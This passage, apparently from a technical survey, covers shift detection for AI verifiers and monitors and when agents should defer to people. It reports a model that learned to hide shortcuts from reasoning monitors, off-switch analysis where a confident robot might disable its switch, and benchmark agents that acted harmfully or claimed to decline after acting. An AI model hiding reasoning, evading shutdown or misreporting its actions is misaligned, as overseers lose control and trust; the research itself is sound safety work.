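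In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of running these tests on images. Most of their methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The best one overall used the outputs of a classifier already trained on the old data, and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each output. The test statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of old and new scores below that cut-off. If 40% of a judge's old scores and 55% of its new ones are below 0.6, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.15. A developer can run the same test on a verifier's scores without any new labels.

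Such a test can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a training set and a test set that researchers usually treat as random samples from one source. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the two sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but judged it harmless. In another experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other. The test raised an alarm, although the classifier's accuracy had not fallen.

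The test can also miss a harmful change that affects few cases. Suppose 1% of a monitor's traffic becomes a new kind of attack. However unusual the attacks' scores are, they change the share of scores below any cut-off by at most 1 percentage point. With n old and n new cases, a test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 1.36 × √(2/n), so it would take about 37,000 of each to detect the attacks. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the new images, their best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 new images and 54% of the time with 1,000.

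One suggested way to find out whether a change is harmful is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then label the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the model does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. This method takes few labels, but it checks only the most unusual inputs, so it can overstate the overall damage and miss errors on inputs that look familiar.

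Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs a two-sample test every day at the 5% level and the data don't change, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is about 79%, assuming the tests are independent.

### Betting against exchangeability

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a monitor that can run indefinitely while keeping the total chance of a false alarm low. It examines one labelled case at a time and turns the model's error on that case into a conformal p-value. If v is the new error and there are n calibration errors, then

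p = (calibration errors above v + u × (1 + calibration errors equal to v)) ÷ (n + 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. In the earlier example, nine calibration errors ran from 0.05 to 0.45. A new error of 0.42 is smaller than just one of them, so p = (1 + u) ÷ 10, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Unusually large errors give small p-values.

If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If each case joins the calibration set after its p-value is computed, the successive p-values are also independent. Nobody can then predict whether the next one will be high or low, so if a bettor steadily makes money from such predictions, that is evidence that the data have changed.

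Suppose the bettor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever p is below 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.5 otherwise. If the data are exchangeable, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. The monitor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. Fair bets cannot raise the average stake above 1, even if the bettor stops on reaching 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. In general, a stake that starts at 1 and changes only through fair bets, called a martingale, has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. This is Ville's inequality.

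Now suppose that a shift makes the model's errors larger, so that p is below 0.5 nine times in ten. The logarithm of the stake then grows on average by

0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.296

per case. Reaching 100 requires a total of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the alarm comes after about 16 cases.

This simple strategy has two weaknesses. The stake tends to shrink unless p is below 0.5 at least 63% of the time, so it shrinks during mild shifts. It also shrinks while nothing changes. After 100 ordinary cases, it would typically be below one millionth, and the same strong shift would then take about 64 cases to trigger an alarm.

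WATCH multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. The bettor makes money when p is below 0.5 if ε = −1, and when p is above 0.5 if ε = 1. If ε = 0, the stake doesn't change. The strategy splits the stake among all three options and keeps moving some of it between them, so part of it survives a long period without a shift.

A second version of WATCH deals with quiet periods more directly. It calculates how much a stake placed at each past moment would have grown by now, and raises an alarm when the sum of these growth factors reaches c. Bets placed just after a shift therefore count in full, whatever happened before. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. With c = 20,000 and 1,000 labelled cases a day, that is at least 20 days.

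### Alarms for what reweighting cannot explain

An ordinary conformal martingale tests for any change in the data, so it can raise an alarm at a harmless shift. WATCH tries to adapt to the shift before raising an alarm. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, based on how far each input is from its nearest neighbours among earlier cases. When this martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate density ratios and uses them to weight the calibration errors, as in weighted conformal prediction.

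If the weights are right and the only change is a covariate shift, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the main stake is not expected to grow. If it still reaches the alarm level, either a conditional shift has occurred or the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work.

The two martingales together help to tell these causes apart. Prinster and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the hospital's patients become much older than those in the training data, both stakes grow. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children but the mix of patients stays the same, only the main stake grows. Both stakes would also grow if the microbe arrived at the same time as the older patients, and the method would then attribute the alarm to the change in patients alone.

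The theorem behind the weighted martingale was wrong in an early version of the paper. Prinster and colleagues found the mistake while revising the paper with help from Claude Opus 5. Each weighted p-value can be evenly spread on its own and still depend on the earlier ones, which would make the bets unfair. The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The kind of covariate shift WATCH tests for meets this condition.

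In practice, the false-alarm bound is still approximate after WATCH starts to adapt, partly because the estimated weights are never exactly right. WATCH also stops adding new cases to the calibration set at that point to save computing time, so if the set happens to have unusually small errors, all later p-values will be lower. This effect should be small with a large calibration set.

The main test of adaptation used a survey of medical spending, with a harmless covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised alarms even though its intervals contained the true value more often than before the shift. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm. A second test mixed brightened photographs with unchanged ones. When the brightening was slight and over half the photographs were unchanged, only the ordinary martingale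 raised an alarm. When the brightening was strong and only 30% were unchanged, both did.

These experiments used tabular data and images, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work. The method could apply to an AI judge, but someone would have to provide the correct verdict for every case the martingale uses.

### Detectors of rising error

WATCH tests for any change in the errors that weighting cannot explain, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test only whether the error rate has risen by more than an acceptable amount. They calculate an upper bound on the old error rate and a lower bound on the new one that remains valid however often the developer checks it. If the upper bound on the old rate is 12% and the developer tolerates a rise of 3 percentage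 points, the method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate passes 15%.

Larger rises trigger the alarm sooner. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the rise.

Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches under conditional shift, using each to monitor conformal intervals. The table shows the number of labelled cases between the shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs. For the first two columns of results, they limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. For the last two, they instead required an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

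| Data | WATCH | Error tracking | WATCH, second version | Error tracking, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as the error trackers. Under the looser one, it was about as fast on the bicycle rental data and faster on the other two datasets. Part of its advantage comes from using the size of each error, whereas the error trackers here used only whether the interval contained the true value. Weighting did not make it faster, since ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast.

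All these delays are measured in labelled cases. If people check a random 2% of an AI judge's verdicts, a delay of 116 labelled cases means that the judge gives about 5,800 verdicts between the shift and the alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to get more out of a small number of labels. A model predicts the errors on all cases, and the labelled cases show how far off its predictions are. Suppose the predicted error rate is 8% over all cases. On the labelled cases, the predicted rate is 9% but the true rate is 14%, which is 5 percentage points higher. The corrected estimate for all cases is then 8% + 5% = 13%.

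This method monitors the average error rate since deployment, so it reacts slowly to a late change. If a judge gets 10% of its first 10,000 verdicts wrong and 20% of the next 1,000, the average rises only to 10.9%. A developer could restart the average periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Two other methods need no labels after deployment. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach. It trains a second model on old labelled data to estimate the first model's errors, then tracks these estimates instead of the true errors. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate the chance that each answer is right, then compares the average estimate on old and new data.

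The suitability filter starts by assuming that accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin, and approves the model only if the data are strong evidence against this. With few new cases, it therefore withholds approval, whereas a detector that looks for evidence of a rise in error would raise no alarm.

| Method | Labels after deployment | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| WATCH | every monitored case | once it adapts, accurate density ratios |
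| Podkopaev and Ramdas | every monitored case | monitored cases represent the live traffic |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | some cases | the labelled cases are a random sample |
| Amoukou and colleagues | none | estimated errors track true errors on new data |
| Suitability filter | none | the signals predict correctness as well as before |

Conditional shift can break the last two assumptions, and no label-free method can rule that out. Analysts who label only the cases a monitor flags can measure how many alarms are false, but they must also label unflagged cases to measure how many attacks the monitor misses.

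### Adjusting the threshold as the truth arrives

With the methods so far, a developer has to decide what to do after an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the width of conformal intervals after every case. Let α be the target rate of misses and αₜ the rate used to build the interval for case t. After the truth is known, the update is

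αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

The method makes no assumption about the data, because αₜ corrects itself at both ends. When it falls to 0 or below, the interval covers the whole scale and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. When it reaches 1 or more, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It can therefore never move more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. This limits the sum of all the updates, and it follows that after T cases

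|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γT)

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.9 points after 10,000. A larger γ tightens this bound and speeds up the response to a shift, but makes the intervals' width less stable.

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. A useless method that returned the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time would also have 90% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference can miss many cases in a row just after a shift and make up for them with very wide intervals later. The guarantee also does not limit errors among the verdicts a system accepts, because the system may abstain on the wide intervals that balance the average.

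The update also needs the correct answer for each case. This suits problems such as forecasting tomorrow's demand, where the answer arrives the next day, but if the verifier judges essays, someone has to grade them. If only a random 2% of cases are labelled, the updates can use just those cases, but collecting 10,000 of them then takes 500,000 verdicts.

### Changes that come from the verifier

A verifier's verdicts can change without any change in its data. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. They altered the reasoning in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating it, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also trained each detector four times from different random starting points to see how often this alone changed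 verdicts on the same text.

In their abstract, Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the instability to this random variation, but their results show this for only one of the six detectors. That detector changed 28.2% of its verdicts, and random variation accounted for 23.2 percentage points of that. For the other five, random variation explained between 27% and 30% of the changes. The share was 30% to the last published decimal for four of them, which would be unlikely if each had been measured separately.

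A further result casts doubt on the 80% figure even for the one detector. Averaging the scores of its four trained versions should have removed much of the random variation, but the share of changed verdicts fell only from 28.2% to 24.1%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much noise to expect. It does suggest that developers should run the verifier again on the same inputs before blaming a shift for changed verdicts. If 8% of an AI judge's verdicts change between two identical runs, a change in 10% of verdicts after a new batch of data arrives is weak evidence that the data have shifted.

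The settings used to run a model can matter more. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models fixed and varied only the numerical precision of the models' weights and the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even as it rises. Providers may change such settings to save memory or as part of a new default.

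They calibrated conformal sets for 90% coverage under one combination of settings and tested them under another, using eight small language models and twelve combinations. The table shows results for deployment at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. "Worst" is the lowest coverage among the eleven mismatched calibrations.

| Questions | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
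|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, about actions on mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

Lowering a model's temperature can remove the right answer from a conformal prediction set. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8. The conformal method scores the right answer as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and, with a threshold of 0.85, includes it in the set. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 16. The right answer's probability falls to 0.06 and its score rises to 0.94, so the set no longer contains it.

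These averages do not show how much a change in precision alone matters, because nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations for each deployment had a different temperature, often a much higher one. The effect varied widely between models, and in some settings coverage rose instead of falling.

Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by calibrating under every combination and using the largest threshold, but this made the sets larger. If the developer knows the new settings, rerunning the model on the old labelled cases is enough. A detector that monitors only inputs can't detect this kind of change, so the developer should also record the settings and compare the verifier's scores on the same cases over time.

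### Detection, abstention and adaptation together

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines shift detection with abstention and retraining. Its system uses language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort customer messages or grade an answer. The main experiments used two small Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Each test stream contained 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 shifted ones. When the shifted cases were messages about entirely new subjects, a detector based on the distance from earlier inputs raised an alarm in 97% or 98% of streams, after about 12 cases. When only the frequency of the labels changed, detectors based on inputs or confidence almost never raised an alarm. Counting how often the model predicted each label detected 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36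 cases. This method raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively, against a target of 5%.

However, label shift had not made the models less accurate in these tests, so most of the extra alarms were for harmless changes. The same count might be more useful for a monitor, because the precision of a monitor's alarms changes with the share of attacks.

To decide when to abstain, the system estimates each answer's risk from signals such as the model's confidence and the number of options. It sets thresholds with the same kind of fixed-order test as *Trust or Escalate*. It also measures each input's distance from known data and applies a stricter threshold, if it has found one, to unfamiliar inputs. The table covers 27 tests for each model (nine shifted datasets and three training runs), with a 10% limit on the accepted-error rate.

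| Rule | 0.6B: tests over the limit | 0.6B: answer rate | 4B: tests over the limit | 4B: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Conformal sets with one option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Simpler risk score, one threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

Most of the improvement on the small model came from the learned risk score, and detecting unfamiliar inputs added very little, since the simpler version did about as well as SHIFT-JEV overall. Using the stricter threshold for every input produced the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. With a limit of 5%, SHIFT-JEV abstained on almost every shifted input.

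Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm also had mixed results. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On a set of customer requests, half of which matched none of the specific options, that share rose from 20% to 38% with the smaller model.

The last part of SHIFT-JEV retrains the model on labelled examples from the new data and keeps the update only if accuracy improves significantly on 80 held-out cases. With the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV averaged 70.5% accuracy across old and new data, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative. With the larger model, it reached 79.9%, slightly below all five alternatives (80.3% to 81.2%). The check had rejected a useful update on financial news three times, because 80 cases were too few to confirm a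 gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

New thresholds calibrated on 160 cases after retraining were also unreliable. On financial news, the larger model answered only 7.3% of cases and got 27% of these wrong, above the 10% limit. A detector can therefore start a repair quickly, but checking the repair takes many more labels than detecting the shift.

### When a monitor's alarms become rarer

A shift that makes a monitor less sensitive can look like an improvement. In October 2026, Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less. Shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model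 writes in its reasoning.

A monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts before the error and 63.6% afterwards, when it would also have raised far fewer alarms. A two-sample test on the alarms would detect a change, but it could not show whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or only mentioning fewer of them. This is a conditional shift, because reasoning that mentions no shortcut has become weaker evidence that the model took none.

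To tell the difference, people or mechanical checks have to examine what the model did in a random sample of tasks, including tasks that raised no alarm. If the model takes a shortcut in 5% of tasks, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 shortcuts. The number the monitor misses would rise from about 6 to about 18.

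## When an agent should stop and ask for help

When a verifier abstains or a shift detector raises an alarm, an agent can stop and ask for help. Each request takes someone's time. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, weighs that cost against the cost of a mistake. The agent should ask when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

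Suppose a coding assistant wants to delete a database table that looks unused. If we score the harm of a wrong deletion at 100 and the burden of a colleague's check at 2, the assistant should ask when the chance of error is above 2%.

At a new company, the verifier's estimated chance of error is still 1%, but 10% of such deletions are wrong. The assistant goes ahead because, at a 1% error rate, the expected loss is 1 from acting and 2 from asking. At the true error rate, the expected loss from acting is 10, which is 8 more than from asking.

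It is safer to compare the expected losses using an upper bound on the error rate in the new setting. If colleagues check 30 deletions that the verifier rated at 1% and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound is still 9.5%, so the assistant should keep asking. Getting the bound below 2% takes 149 checks without a mistake. Even if the true rate is 1%, a run of 149 contains at least one mistake 78% of the time, so the assistant would usually need more. Unnecessary requests do fairly little harm. At a true rate of 1%, each one wastes 1, compared with the 8 lost by acting alone at a true rate of 10%. The early requests also supply the labels for the bound, as long as the assistant asks about every case, not just the doubtful ones.

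### A robot that asks when several actions remain plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

- A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
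- The language model gives each option a probability.
- The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
- If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses among the remaining options, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

For a target success rate of 85%, conformal calibration sets a score threshold that the correct option reaches in at least 85% of scenarios. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both reach the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl reaches it, so the robot uses that bowl.

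Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios. Labeling them took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. To be 99% confident that a particular set of this size achieves 85%, they have to calibrate for about 89%.

Longer tasks need a further change because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct step. A task whose correct steps got 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.4. If 0.4 reaches the threshold, so do the other two, so a single threshold is enough to make the right option available at every step.

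The table shows results on real robots. The comparison method adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
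| Sorting food, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer requests for help, though it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks. The instructions were ambiguous by design, so everyday tasks might need less help. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, which is why the success rate on kitchen tasks fell below the 85% target.

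The guarantee also counts the plans that a person chose. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone 33% of the time, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If the robot chose all of the wrong plans alone, it was wrong in 39% of those cases, about as often as the robot that never asked for help. The guarantee does not exclude this worst case.

Exchangeability here means that new tasks, including their surroundings, instructions and users' goals, come from the same source as the calibration tasks. Moving to a household with different objects or vaguer instructions can break this assumption. Someone can switch to a different language model without breaking it, as long as they recalibrate. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still met the 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

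Wan and colleagues describe two later systems that adjust when they ask for help during use. AIM learns to predict when a supervisor would intervene. Sirius-Fleet predicts failures across a group of deployed robots and relaxes its thresholds as the robots improve. These methods suit robots that keep changing, but KnowNo's guarantee would not apply to them because it depends on a fixed threshold and an unchanging source of tasks.

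### How misplaced confidence removes the reason to defer

An agent may also have to decide whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. A robot that aims to maximise value for a person has a plan whose value to that person is uncertain. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

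Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot gives it a 60% chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows the plan's true value, they allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

If the robot is 99% confident, it calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so acting alone seems better whenever asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.1. If the true chance is still 60%, waiting would be worth 4 more than acting.

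Deferring is valuable because the person's decision is linked to the plan's true value. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other options. If the person is perfectly rational and knows the plan's value, waiting is never worse than the best of those options, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

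Real overseers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the ±10 example, let p be the robot's confidence and e the chance that the overseer decides wrongly. The gain from deferring is then

10 × (1 − p − e)

so the robot gains from deferring only if e is below 1 − p, its own chance of error. At 60% confidence, an overseer can be wrong up to 40% of the time and still be worth consulting. At 99% confidence, the limit is 1%, which few people would meet.

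Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how much more likely the overseer is to allow a plan as its value rises, and c is the chance that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the overseer is perceptive, and less when it strongly expects the plan to be good or bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns the person's preferences from signals. In that model, if the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

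A robot made to doubt everything does little useful work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says that a robot needs a fine balance between too much certainty and too little. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the available evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

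A wrong prior (the robot's initial beliefs) is a more serious problem. A robot that gives zero probability to the plan being harmful has to treat every veto as a mistake, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. More data does not necessarily help either, since a robot that considers only wrong explanations can become more confident in one of them. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

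### Learning when to hand over control

Asking for help whenever confidence is low works only if an agent's confidence tracks its mistakes in the new setting. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

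The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that supplied the next action when asked. The first agent asked for help whenever a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. Across 1,000 levels, asking improved results with every measure, even when the agent rarely asked. But with the five measures based on its action probabilities, the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

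Asking for help at random moments did better than all five measures and matched an anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor can guide the agent before it passes the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two request policies directly on the test levels to see what was possible. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the first agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. From this behaviour, Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent had no internal representation of the coin. They did not test the features directly, but a missing representation would explain why the agent's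 uncertainty did not rise as it passed the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, a novice agent decides at every step whether it or an expert should act. The benchmark deducts a fraction of the average reward per step each time the expert acts, and a method's score combines its results over several such fractions.

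No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, was one of the stronger methods. The win counts probably make the results look less consistent than they were, because many methods were variants of each other and could split the wins. Simple confidence measures clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 environments.

The novice cannot practise with the expert before the test, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the test to tune each method. On the training tasks, the novice acted as the expert, and a weaker copy trained on fewer tasks acted as the novice. This worked well, and tuning on the real test conditions gave little further improvement in most environments. But they left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak copy, and the procedure requires knowing how well the novice does on the new tasks.

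Request policies trained directly on the test environments did much better in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the simplicity of the rules, most of which compare one number with a threshold. The experts were programs and every request in a test carried the same penalty, so the results are weak evidence about human helpers who get tired or have to interrupt other work.

### Agents that carry on when they should stop

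Agents built on language models can also ask in words, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to act. For example, a file's metadata might give its version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. Other changes remove a needed detail, introduce contradictory instructions or make a tool fail.

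Each normal task is paired with an altered version, and an agent gets credit for the pair only if it acts on the normal task and declines or asks for clarification on the altered one. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and random choices score at most 25%. Liu and colleagues checked the result by combining the log of the agent's actions with an AI judge's verdict on its final message.

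On average, the 17 models handled 80.6% of the normal tasks correctly, but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got the most pairs right, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Success on a normal task hardly predicted success on its altered version, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

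The agents responded to the altered tasks in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but did not explain the problem | 17.8% |
| Carried on as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then stated that it had declined | 2.6% |

Counting the harmless but unexplained stops as successes would raise the success rate from 59.9% to 77.7%, but these stops still leave the user unaware that a decision is needed. The last group is small but the most dangerous. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

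In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output, so these failures did not come from a lack of information. The agents were also barely more likely to decline when the stakes were higher. They declined 63.0% of the altered tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62.0% of those that only asked for a report. Under Chow's rule, they should decline more readily when a mistake is harder to undo.

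### What theory can guarantee

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption and ask whether an agent can learn without causing a catastrophe, or irreparable harm. At each step the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The aim is to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run while asking less and less often.

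In general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks for help. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. Learning the safe action in one section doesn't reveal the safe action in any other, and a wrong action causes a catastrophe 1 time in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most about 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It acts wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe actions would never cause one.

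Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two main assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that a mentor's answer is nearly as safe in a similar situation:

extra risk ≤ L × distance between the two situations

With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, reusing the answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The other is that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm then works as follows:

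- Give each candidate policy a weight.
- At random steps, ask the mentor and lower the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
- At other steps, pick a policy with probability proportional to its weight, and look at the action it proposes.
- If the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, take it. Otherwise, ask.

Learning from the mentor limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. As the run gets longer, the extra risk over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

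Requests for help may become rarer very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks in about 10% of a million steps, and an agent with n = 10 asks in about 72%. Describing a language model agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers.

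Local generalisation is also hard to guarantee for software. Commands to delete "backup" and "backup_old" look almost identical, but one may be harmless and the other disastrous. The result requires a similarity measure that separates such cases, and text-based unfamiliarity scores may not separate them.

The risk in this model depends only on the current situation and action, and avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward and whose actions can permanently change what they can do later. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help again goes to zero. Both results measure the agent against its mentor, so neither guarantees a careful agent if the mentor is careless.

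### When the helper is wrong too

Chow's rule, as stated above, assumes that the helper is always right. If the helper can be wrong, asking is worthwhile when

(agent's chance of error − helper's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of asking

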